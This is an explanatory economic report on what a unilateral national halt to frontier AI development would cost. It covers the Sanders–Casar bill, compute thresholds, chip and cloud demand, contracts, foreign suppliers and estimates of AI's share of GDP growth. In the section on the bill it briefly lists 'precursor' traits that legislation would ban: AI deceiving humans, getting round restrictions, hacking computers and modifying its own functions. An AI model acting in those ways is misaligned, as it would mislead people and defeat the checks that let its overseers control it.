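# The economic costs to a country of halting frontier AI development on its own

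## What a national halt would forbid, and how its cost is counted

A unilateral halt is a ban or pause on frontier AI development that one country adopts without waiting for others. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and in 2026 a handful of companies, most of them American, build them. A country that stopped this work would lose sales, investment, tax revenue, and perhaps some years of faster growth. The size of the loss is hard to estimate, partly because no country has tried a halt and partly because "halt" covers measures that forbid very different things.

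### How a frontier model is made and used

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. Training sets the weights. The developer feeds the model text, compares its prediction with the actual next word, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of words. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, selected set of material, such as medical notes or conversations that human raters liked. Inference means running the finished model for users, which does not change the weights.

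All of this happens on specialised chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Developers own some of these chips and rent many more from the hyperscalers, the few companies that own the largest cloud data centres, such as Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. The same chips can be used to train models and to run them for customers, so a law against training does not make the hardware worthless.

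Lawmakers who want to restrict training need a limit they can set before anyone knows what a model will be able to do. Most proposals use a compute threshold, which is a legal limit on the number of operations that go into training a model. A common rule of thumb estimates that number as six times the number of weights times the number of word fragments in the training text. Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, has 405 billion weights and learned from about 15.6 trillion fragments, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Meta published that model in July 2024 for anyone to download. It is now a trailing-edge model, meaning one that was at or near the frontier some time ago and that cheaper or openly available models have since matched. Its training compute is still well above the threshold of 10^25 operations that the main American bill would set.

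A run of 10^25 operations is also less unusual than it sounds. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. At 40 per cent of that rate, the run takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 10,000 chips. Renting the chips at an assumed $2.50 an hour each would cost about $17 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments.

A fixed computation threshold would also permit increasingly capable models, eventually including ones its drafters meant to stop. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight months. At that rate, a level of performance that takes 10^25 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over two years.

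### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most detailed proposal for a single country is the US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced it on 23 September as S. 5493, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, followed in the House a day later with H.R. 10538, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause, to be followed by a licensing system.

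The permanent ban covers superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines this as either a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An early one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains. Their later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, uses "exceeds" and "most domains". A model that only equals a competent professional at many desk jobs could therefore be covered by the early wording but not the later one.

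The ban on superintelligence itself would affect only products that nobody yet sells, but the bill also covers any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which may extend its reach much further. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the bill, quotes its definition of a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It reports that the bill lists six and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one. They include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and a system modifying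 its own functions.

The sponsors say in their own press release that today's models have some of these abilities. If they are right, Reason argues, the bill would outlaw AI that frontier companies have already built. Reason also cites a November 2026 assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI within research. It is debatable whether a doubling counts as "greatly".

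Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* takes a milder view, in which the Act would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. The cost depends greatly on which reading is right. Under the mild one, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep running and the country forgoes only their successors, whereas under the harsh one, companies must withdraw products that other firms already depend on. The quoted text favours the harsh reading, but not conclusively, because the sponsors' summary has a new federal agency supervising "the removal of dangerous capabilities", which suggests that a company could repair a model and keep it on the market.

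The pause would start at once and apply to every system trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations, a threshold that the secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust each year. The Standard reports that during the pause nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one not yet released. Taken literally, this would stop a bank from adapting the 2024 Llama model for its fraud desk, and a developer from retraining a released model to fix a security flaw.

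The pause has no end date. According to Stan, it would end when the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Congress would have to fund that department and the Senate would have to confirm its head, so no one can predict how long the pause would last.

After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. According to Roll Call, it would have to file its plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment. The department could order a dangerous system off the internet, or require its owner to alter it or shut it down. Individuals who recklessly breach certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be banned from the industry for 10 years. Companies could lose their authorisation, intellectual property and assets. Because recklessness is enough for a conviction, careful firms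 would probably stay well within the legal limits and avoid some work that the law allows.

The bill instructs the government to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere. But the pause would take effect whether or not either was in place, which makes it unilateral. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, had objected to a unilateral pause.

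The bill is a long way from becoming law. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), said it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress of the time. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, but both versions are still in committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, an original backer, wants the pause, the regulation and the ban at the top of the agenda on the new Congress's first day. Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, and thinks it might attract Republicans. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release,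 so any such law would need him to change his mind or two thirds of each chamber to override his veto.

### Stricter thresholds, tool AI and a stop to construction

Other plans would forbid different things. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024) begins with "Phase 0", a set of laws it says each country should pass immediately to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Like the precursor list in the American bill, these laws would restrict AI by capability, forbidding work on superintelligence, AI that improves other AI, AI that can break out of its environment, and AI without known bounds. The last prohibition would shift the burden of proof to the developer, who would have to show in advance what a system will be unable to do. Powerful models that were still allowed would need licences.

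*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. A country acting alone could copy the treaty's limits into national law. They would ban training runs of 10^24 operations or more, cap further training of an existing model at a tenth of that, and require monitoring of any cluster with more than the equivalent of sixteen H100 chips. On the assumptions used above, a run at the 10^24 threshold would cost about $1.7 million in chip rental, so the law could apply to university groups and mid-sized start-ups.

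At the looser end, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes a cap of 10^27 operations, roughly $1.7 billion of rental on the same assumptions. Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, is mainly concerned about systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would leave AI without that combination legal and encourage much of it as tool AI, meaning AI built for a bounded task under human direction. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins may outperform every biologist and still be a tool, because it does only that task and only when asked. A driverless car also lacks the full combination, because it acts by itself but can only drive.

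Most proposals contain some version of this carve-out, even if only because they don't mention systems below the threshold. Casar has said that his bill would not pause all AI, and has spoken enthusiastically about medical breakthroughs. The boundary is still awkward for economists, because many businesses get their tools by fine-tuning or instructing a general model. If a law exempts those tools but halts development of the underlying model, the tools become outdated.

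The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced on 25 March as S. 4214, is much wider. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes national rules on safety, jobs, utility costs, pollution and labour standards. Legisletter's *S. 4214* defines these data centres as sites used for AI at scale, or sites above 20 megawatts that either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or use advanced liquid or immersion cooling. Twenty megawatts would power a thousand racks at 20 kilowatts each. The definition covers buildings that only run finished models, for hospitals for example, as well as those that train new ones.

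The motives behind the moratorium bill are also wider. The findings in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quote predictions by Elon Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei about job losses. Some of the support for limiting construction has little to do with AI research. Landes cites a count of roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres in the November elections, of which about 33 restrictive ones passed, mainly because of concern about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

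Each of the two American bills would allow roughly what the other forbids. The moratorium would let OpenAI keep training frontier models in existing data centres, while the Sanders–Casar pause would let it build any number of new ones as long as it trained no frontier models in them.

### What counts as a loss

Even when the terms of a halt are settled, its cost depends on whether it is measured in gross domestic product (GDP) or in welfare. GDP is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Welfare is how well off its people are, including in ways that have no market price. A free chatbot that saves a student two hours of drudgery raises welfare but adds almost nothing to GDP. The benefit of a halt that lowers the risk of a catastrophe is also left out of GDP, unless one counts the output that the catastrophe would have destroyed.

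A resource cost makes the country poorer, while a transfer only moves money between people in it. The penalties in the Sanders–Casar bill include both. If the government seized a company's offices, it would transfer their value from shareholders to taxpayers, and the country would still have the offices. The department would impose a resource cost if it had a finished model shut down for good, because the country would lose the use of it and nobody would receive its value.

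The cost over time depends on whether a halt lowers output once or slows its growth. In an economy growing by 2 per cent a year, a one-off loss of 1 per cent that leaves the growth rate unchanged keeps output 1 per cent below its old path. If growth instead slows by a tenth of a percentage point, the gap is 0.1 per cent after one year, 1 per cent after ten and 2.9 per cent after thirty, and it keeps widening. A two-year pause that slowed growth by this much would leave output 0.2 per cent below its old path, either permanently or until the country caught up by adopting the better models that had appeared in the meantime.

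The textbook way to separate these effects is the production function Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and α, between zero and one, reflects capital's share of income. A is total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital and the usual measure of technical progress. Cancelled data centres reduce K, while worse software across the country's offices holds back A. Any lasting slowdown in growth from a halt would come mostly through A.

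Most confusion comes from treating an accounting contribution as a causal loss. Statisticians can add up this year's increase in AI spending, subtract imported equipment, divide by last year's GDP and report AI's net contribution to growth in tenths of a percentage point. That figure describes the accounts correctly, but growth would not necessarily have been lower by the same amount without AI, because the money, electricity and electricians would have been put to other uses. The cost of a halt is the difference between how the economy would have performed without it, known as the counterfactual, and how it performs under the halt.

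These measures can differ widely. In an invented example, a country that produces $30 trillion a year halts frontier development, and its technology companies cancel $100 billion of data-centre orders. Chips and other equipment worth $60 billion would have come from abroad, so the cancellations threaten only $40 billion of domestic production, about 0.13 per cent of GDP. If the builders and engineers who would have produced $30 billion of this find equally productive work within the year, the year's lost output is $10 billion, a tenth of the value of the cancelled orders. The companies still have their $100 billion, or have not borrowed it, but they lose the data centres and whatever those would have earned in later years.

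Suppose instead that the companies' shares fall by $100 billion, before any production has stopped or any jobs have been lost. If foreigners hold a fifth of the shares, residents are $80 billion poorer on paper and respond by spending a little less, which is called the wealth effect. If they cut their spending by three cents a year for each dollar lost, their spending falls by $2.4 billion a year. Share prices reflect the future profits investors expect, so adding the $100 billion to a separate estimate of lost profits counts the same loss twice.

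A $100 billion fall in output, by contrast, means that the country produces that much less in goods and services, and that its people's incomes fall by the same amount, a third of one per cent. If the loss recurs every year, it is far larger than the other two. Discounted at 3 per cent a year, a permanent annual loss of $100 billion is worth about $3.3 trillion today.

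## Lost business for chipmakers and cloud providers

Frontier developers spend more on computing than on anything else, so a halt would quickly hurt the cloud providers and chipmakers that supply it. How much they lose would depend on the share of that computing used to make new models rather than run finished ones.

### How developers divide their computing

In the oldest detailed estimate, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, put OpenAI's 2024 spending at about $5 billion on research and development and $1.8 billion on inference. The figures come from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a forecast. Epoch AI also had to guess how OpenAI spread its research costs over several years.

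Only about a tenth of the $5 billion went on final training runs, which produced the models OpenAI released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers that had disclosed their accounts to list in Hong Kong. Final runs took 22.6 per cent of research computing at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. The sample is only three companies, and the cost of each run is an estimate.

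A compute threshold applies to individual systems, so a limit of 10^25 operations would leave most experiments legal, because they are far smaller than the final run. But a developer barred from the final run has little reason to pay for the experiments that prepare for it. Final runs made up about 7 per cent of OpenAI's computing in 2024, while research and development as a whole made up almost three quarters.

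By 2025 OpenAI was dividing its computing roughly evenly between research and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The company's audited accounts for that year show a larger share for research. Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up* notes that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development and $6.05 billion for cost of revenue, which is mostly inference. That is a split of 64 to 36, but Microsoft was only one of OpenAI's suppliers.

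The best figures for 2026 come from the prospectus that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published in October before selling shares to the public. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that at most 27 per cent of this went on serving paying customers, down from at most 44 per cent a year earlier, and that at least 66 per cent went on training, research and internal use. Internal use includes running Claude for Anthropic's staff, which a ban on training might still allow.

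OpenAI may have moved in the same direction. Sacra, a private-company research firm, puts OpenAI's inference costs at a projected $14.1 billion in 2026. Epoch AI says the company has committed to spend roughly $50 billion on computing that year. If both figures hold, inference will account for less than a third of that spending. The figures come from different sources, and neither is audited.

### From banned work to lost demand

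A simple formula turns these shares into a loss:

lost demand = share of compute used for banned work × (1 − share of that compute redirected to inference or permitted training)

The first term has to refer to the whole market, because chipmakers and cloud providers also sell to thousands of firms that train no frontier models. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 put the combined computing capacity of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI at the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million were then operating worldwide, or 12 million if new chips take six months rather than three to install. The five developers therefore used between 38 and 51 per cent of the total. All five belong to American companies, so an American halt would affect all of them.

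In a low case, the halt stops only final training runs and the fine-tuning of large models. This case assumes that such work takes a tenth of the five developers' computing, that the five use 40 per cent of the world's AI compute, and that three quarters of the freed capacity is put to other uses. Lost demand is then 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 1 per cent of world demand for AI compute.

In a middle case, the research stops too. This frees half of the developers' computing, and half of that is put to other uses, so the loss is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10 per cent. In a high case, the five developers use half of the world's AI compute and spend two thirds of it on research and training. Only a tenth of the freed capacity is put to other uses, so the loss is 30 per cent.

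The shares of training capacity redirected to other customers are assumptions, since nobody has yet tried to move so much computing at once. They should also include only capacity that serves customers who would otherwise have gone unserved. If a former training chip serves a customer for whom the cloud provider would have bought a new chip, the provider keeps its income but Nvidia loses a sale.

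For most of 2026, many customers for computing went unserved. Anthropic told investors that it had consistently faced conditions in which "customer demand exceeds available compute", and it was paying extra for short-term capacity. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30 per cent that year. A halt in those months would have freed computing capacity during a shortage.

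The market for AI computing looked less tight by the end of the year. OpenAI was still spending faster than forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*, but the same outlet was by then reporting unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45 per cent in the third quarter, a third of the previous quarter's rate, according to Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*, which adds that companies of all kinds had begun to limit their engineers' spending on AI.

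Anthropic's accounts can also be used to estimate roughly how long the redirection would take. Its total computing bill in the first half of 2026 was 3.8 times what it spent on serving paying customers, and its spending on serving them had grown 2.3-fold in a year. If that growth continued, paying customers would fill all the capacity Anthropic was already renting in about 19 months. It would probably take longer, because demand has grown partly due to better models, and the models would have stopped improving.

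### Why new orders would fall further than use

Owners could switch their training chips to inference after a halt, but part of what they paid for would go to waste. Training clusters have very fast connections between thousands of chips, and much inference needs less than that.

Chip owners would earn less for each hour of computing they rent out. The number of installed chips is fixed in the short run, and running a chip costs little compared with buying it, so owners would cut prices before they switched chips off. If each 1 per cent price cut brings in about 1 per cent more use, clearing a 10 per cent surplus would take a price cut of roughly 10 per cent. Hospitals, start-ups and university groups that rent chips would gain much of what cloud providers lost, so this part of the loss would largely be a transfer.

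Lower rents reduce orders for new chips more than they reduce the use of existing ones. Suppose a chip costs $40,000, including its share of the building and network, and lasts five years. It is rented out 70 per cent of the time and costs 30 cents to run for each rented hour. After running costs, it earns about $67,000 over its life at a rent of $2.50 an hour, but only about $37,000 at $1.50. At the lower rent, an owner would keep running a chip they already had, but nobody would order another because it wouldn't earn back the $40,000.

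If a halt reduces the amount of compute buyers need, their orders fall by a larger percentage, especially when growth is slow. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026. At that rate, buyers with 100 units would order 200 more to reach 300. If a halt cuts what they need at the end of the year by 10 per cent, to 270, they order 170, which is 15 per cent less. Had they planned to grow only to 150, the same cut would have reduced their orders by 30 per cent. The extra drop is temporary. If the stock triples again in the second year from the lower level, orders that year are 10 per cent below the old plan.

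The table below applies the first-year drop to two amounts. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $194 billion in the year to January 2026 and has grown since, so the dollar losses would now be larger. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025, and Epoch AI's figure of roughly 70 per cent annual growth implies about $700 billion for 2026.

| | Low | Middle | High |
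|---|---|---|---|
| Lost demand for AI compute | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| Fall in first-year orders | 1.5% | 15% | 45% |
| Nvidia data-centre revenue, from $194 billion | $3 billion | $29 billion | $87 billion |
| Four hyperscalers' capital spending, from $700 billion | $11 billion | $105 billion | $315 billion |

The two dollar rows overlap because the hyperscalers are among Nvidia's largest customers, so adding them would count some spending twice. The bottom row is probably too high, since the $700 billion includes warehouses, ordinary servers and half-finished buildings. Nvidia's share of the loss is also uncertain, because some of the cancelled orders would have gone to Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with TPUs, the AI chips Google designs. Anthropic runs Claude on TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as Nvidia's.

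### Nvidia's sales under export controls

Like a halt, American export controls removed demand by law, and their effect on sales has been measured. In November 2023, soon after the government tightened the rules, Nvidia told investors that China and the other affected places had accounted for 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue. In the quarter to January 2024, China's share fell to a mid-single-digit percentage. Nvidia's total data-centre revenue still rose by 27 per cent from the previous quarter, to $18.4 billion, because other buyers were waiting to buy.

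The next round was more abrupt. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use, and said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter. It expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter. Data-centre revenue in that quarter was $41.1 billion, so the expected loss was about 16 per cent of the data-centre sales Nvidia would otherwise have made, close to the middle case above. Nvidia made the $8 billion estimate while it was lobbying against the controls.

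Even then, revenue was 5 per cent higher than in the previous quarter. Nvidia also sold about $650 million of H20s to a buyer outside China. That sale was modest because the H20 was built for the Chinese market. The chips that American developers use for training would be far easier to resell.

The comparison with export controls probably understates how much business chipmakers would lose under a halt. The controls took away customers in one country while American developers were competing for every chip Nvidia could make. Under a halt, those developers would buy fewer chips.

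### Contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic

Long contracts give cloud providers some protection and make up much of their backlogs of signed but undelivered orders. Tom's Hardware counts roughly $782–807 billion in named computing deals for Anthropic. About $430 billion of that is with Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, under contracts that give Anthropic no ordinary right to cancel. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, Reuters worked from an earlier draft of the prospectus and put the total at no less than $518 billion over a decade, about 80 per cent of which Anthropic cannot cancel or must pay regardless of use. The totals differ mainly because some include equipment leases and optional capacity.

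SpaceXAI is more exposed to a halt. Anthropic has agreed to pay it about $3.1 billion a month for Nvidia chips into 2029, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic suddenly needed less computing, it would presumably drop this contract first.

Contracts protect chipmakers and cloud providers only as long as their customers can pay. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost it about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the full capacity, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. Anthropic's own customers have promised far less. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of them can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. If a halt slowed Anthropic's growth, its suppliers might have to either renegotiate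 or try to collect from a customer that could not pay.

A halt could also help a developer's finances. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* reports that OpenAI forecasts $840 billion of revenue from 2026 to 2030, $856 billion of spending on computing and $262 billion of other spending. If half of the computing is for research and OpenAI could cancel that half, the $278 billion shortfall would become a $150 billion surplus. This assumes that revenue would still grow almost tenfold without better models, which is hard to believe, and that suppliers would let OpenAI out of its contracts.

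In the middle case, half of a developer's computing is banned and half of that is switched to other work, so the developer needs a quarter less from its cloud providers. Microsoft had a commercial backlog of $625 billion at the end of 2025 and said that about 45 per cent of it came from OpenAI. A quarter of OpenAI's share is roughly $70 billion, which would be at risk. Oracle's backlog was $523 billion in November 2025 and included a reported $300 billion contract with OpenAI, a quarter of which is $75 billion. CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company that specialises in AI, had a backlog of about $56 billion in September 2025 and $22.4 billion of OpenAI contracts, which puts about $6 billion at risk. For Amazon, a quarter of Anthropic's minimum commitment of $110 billion is about $28 billion.

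These amounts all cover several years of deliveries, so they can't be compared directly with the annual losses in the table. The backlog figures are also about a year old and have changed since. They don't reflect differences in the companies' financial strength either. Microsoft and Amazon could offer the freed capacity to their huge existing customer base, while CoreWeave and Oracle have borrowed heavily to build for a few large tenants.

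Anthropic is also taking on more of this risk itself. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company intends to set up its own data centres, and Hindustan Times describes a programme to buy chips from suppliers such as Broadcom and install them in rented buildings. Anthropic, rather than a cloud provider, would be left with the surplus chips in those buildings.

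### Suppliers abroad

Much of the loss would fall outside the country that imposed the halt. Epoch AI assumes that about 70 per cent of the hyperscalers' capital spending is in the United States, so about $30 billion of the middle case's $105 billion cut would fall on sites elsewhere. The American sites also import most of their computing equipment. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, by de Soyres, Haag and colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2026), puts world trade in servers, graphics cards and related parts at $272 billion in the first half of 2025, up 65 per cent from a year earlier. The three customs categories behind that figure include some ordinary computer parts and miss some AI equipment.

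Taiwan has the most to lose. Its exports of these goods to the United States reached about 14 per cent of its GDP in the second quarter of 2025. If American orders fell by 15 per cent, Taiwan would lose exports worth about 2 per cent of GDP, or about 6 per cent in the high case. Taiwanese incomes would fall by less than exports, because exported servers contain imported memory and other parts. TSMC could also offer some of its freed production lines to makers of phone and computer chips, though probably at lower prices.

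South Korea is exposed mainly through SK Hynix and Samsung, which make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. They could switch some of that capacity back to ordinary memory. Mexico assembles servers almost entirely for the American market, so its exports would drop sharply. Most of the parts come from Taiwan, though, so Taiwan would bear much of the loss. Vietnam sells to a wider range of countries.

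ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, supplies TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung. They buy its machines mainly to expand or modernise, so a moderate fall in chip orders could cause a larger fall in machine orders. Any fall in ASML's revenue would come later, because customers order these machines long before delivery.

If exports stayed legal, foreign developers could buy some of the chips that American ones no longer wanted. In the middle case, about 1.6 million H100 equivalents of the 2025 stock would sit idle, nearly as many as OpenAI was using at the end of that year. MiniMax and Z.ai are far too small to buy that many. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax spent $142 million on research computing in the first nine months of 2025 and Z.ai spent $183 million in the first six, whereas Anthropic spent $4.1 billion over the full year. China's larger technology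 groups could buy much more, but American export controls are designed to restrict sales to them.

Other buyers would take time to appear. De Soyres and colleagues found that the European Union's imports of AI hardware had grown only slightly in recent years, and that several countries in Asia and the Middle East were planning large expansions. Foreign developers might also need less computing than American developers did to reach the same level, since they could copy methods that had worked and skip many of the failed experiments. Denain and Wu found some support for this at MiniMax, which spent a larger share of its research computing on final runs than OpenAI did. They found little support for it at Z.ai.

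## Lost investment and its weight in GDP

The damage to American GDP from a halt depends on what AI investment consists of and where it comes from, as well as on how much of it stops. Most of the production lost is foreign when an American company cancels an order for servers from Taiwan or Mexico, but American when it cancels the building that would have housed them.

### How a server enters the accounts

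Statisticians can measure GDP by adding up spending on final goods and services:

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

GDP is the sum of household consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, minus imports. AI spending falls under several of these categories. Data-centre buildings, servers and software count as investment, a personal ChatGPT subscription counts as consumption, and a foreign firm's use of an American cloud counts as an export. Training a model can also count as investment. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI training a new model on Amazon's cloud. If OpenAI books the cost as research and development, it counts in the national accounts as investment in intellectual property. A carmaker's subscription to the same model adds nothing directly to GDP, because its cost is already in the price of the cars.

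The GDP formula subtracts imports only to remove foreign production already counted in spending figures such as investment, so it is misleading to describe imports as a drag on GDP, as commentators often do. Suppose a company imports a server for $1 million and pays an American crew $100,000 to install it. Investment rises by $1.1 million, imports rise by $1 million, and GDP rises by the $100,000 that Americans produced. If the company cancels the server, investment and imports both fall, and GDP falls by the crew's $100,000.

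A category's contribution to GDP growth is its share of GDP multiplied by its growth rate. According to Carpinelli and her co-authors at the Bank of Italy, investment in information processing equipment and software was about 4 per cent of GDP in the first quarter of 2025 and grew at an annual rate of 36 per cent, so it contributed about 1.4 percentage points to growth. (An annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a year, and all the quarterly figures below use it.) Imports of computers and peripherals rose at a rate of 236 per cent in the same quarter. Carpinelli and her co-authors put the contribution at almost 0.3 points after subtracting technology imports.

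Subtracting all computer imports from equipment investment may have understated AI's contribution in that quarter. Investment in computers grew at a rate of 104 per cent, less than half as fast as imports of them, so some of the machines had probably gone into warehouses. The accounts record those machines as inventories, not equipment investment. The same subtraction will overstate AI's contribution later, when companies install them.

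### Why the estimates run from 92 per cent to nothing

The best-known and highest estimate comes from Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, who calculated in September 2025 that investment in information processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of American growth in the first half of that year. Without it, growth would have been 0.1 per cent, as Fortune (2025) reported. Furman used a broad category and did not subtract imports. The share was also high partly because growth was slow. Growth averaged about 1.6 per cent in the first half of 2025, so 92 per cent of it was about 1.5 percentage points. If growth had averaged 4 per cent, the same 1.5 points would have been little more than a third of it.

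Evercore ISI, an investment research firm, studied the same half-year and found a share of 70 per cent before subtracting imports. After subtracting them, its result was close to that of Carpinelli and her co-authors, who put the net contribution at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 percentage points in the first three quarters of 2025. They describe this as about a fifth of growth, although their rounded figures give a share closer to 15 per cent.

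Other estimates were even lower, with Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, calling the contribution in 2025 "basically zero" and the economics writer Joseph Politano putting it at 0.2 points. Estimates are this low when imports cancel nearly everything the investment adds. Economists at the Royal Bank of Canada reached a similar conclusion about Canada, where, according to Global News' *AI is not adding to Canada's GDP*, 75 per cent of the computer equipment is imported.

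Estimates for 2026 are mostly higher. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, Knightley (2026), an economist at the Dutch bank ING, calculated AI's share of growth in several ways for the year to the second quarter. Investment in all information processing equipment, software and data-centre construction accounted for 50 per cent of growth, but that category includes photocopiers and medical instruments. Counting only computers and software lowered the share to 44 per cent, and subtracting net imports of computers and chips lowered it to 36 per cent. He settled on about a third, to allow for investment unrelated to AI. With growth of a little over 2 per cent, that is about 0.7 percentage points.

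Federal Reserve staff reached a similar figure for a single quarter. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) counted power facilities along with software, data centres and computers, and put the net contribution at about 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1 per cent growth in the first quarter of 2026. They subtract less for imports than most estimates do. Because households buy some of the imported computers, the researchers scale the trade figures down by capital goods' share of trade in capital and consumer goods. If that share were 60 per cent, they would subtract roughly 60 per cent of the computer trade deficit. They also warn that their power category includes electrical work for factories and utilities with no link to AI. Wells Fargo put the contribution after imports at about a quarter of the past year's growth, according to Marketplace's *Second quarter GDP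 growth is brought to you by the letters A* (2026).

Software is the weakest part of most of these estimates. Spending on it is about three times as large as spending on computers, and nobody knows how much of its growth is due to AI. Companies would have bought more accounting and payroll software even without AI.

Other analysts compare investment with its earlier trend, which removes some of the spending that would have happened anyway. *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP*, published by the economics newsletter *The Overshoot*, estimates that GDP in the second quarter of 2025 was 0.2 to 0.3 per cent higher than if investment in data-centre construction, computers and communications equipment had followed its earlier trend. Panday and Gruenwald, economists at S&P Global, also included power construction, software, research and other equipment, and found a gain of about 0.5 per cent for the same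 quarter. These gains in the level of GDP built up over several years, so comparing them with a quarterly growth rate makes them look much larger than they are relative to the economy.

The Overshoot argues that the official data also leave out much of what the five largest builders spend, and that the AI boom would have raised GDP by about 0.6 per cent if the statistics included that spending.

Furman has since made a trend estimate that is far less dramatic than his 92 per cent figure. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, finds that by the third quarter of 2026 spending on data centres and their equipment had climbed to 1.3 per cent of GDP above its old trend. He assumes that 75 per cent of the extra spending went on imports, which leaves about 0.3 per cent of GDP for American producers. He then ran the extra spending through FRB/US, a model of the economy that Federal Reserve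 staff use for forecasting. In the model, output rises further as builders and suppliers spend what they earn, but higher interest rates reduce it. The estimated gain in output was again about 0.3 per cent, with unemployment 0.1 percentage points lower. This is compatible with the 92 per cent figure, which is an accounting share for one weak half-year, while the new estimate is measured against a counterfactual.

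### The third quarter of 2026

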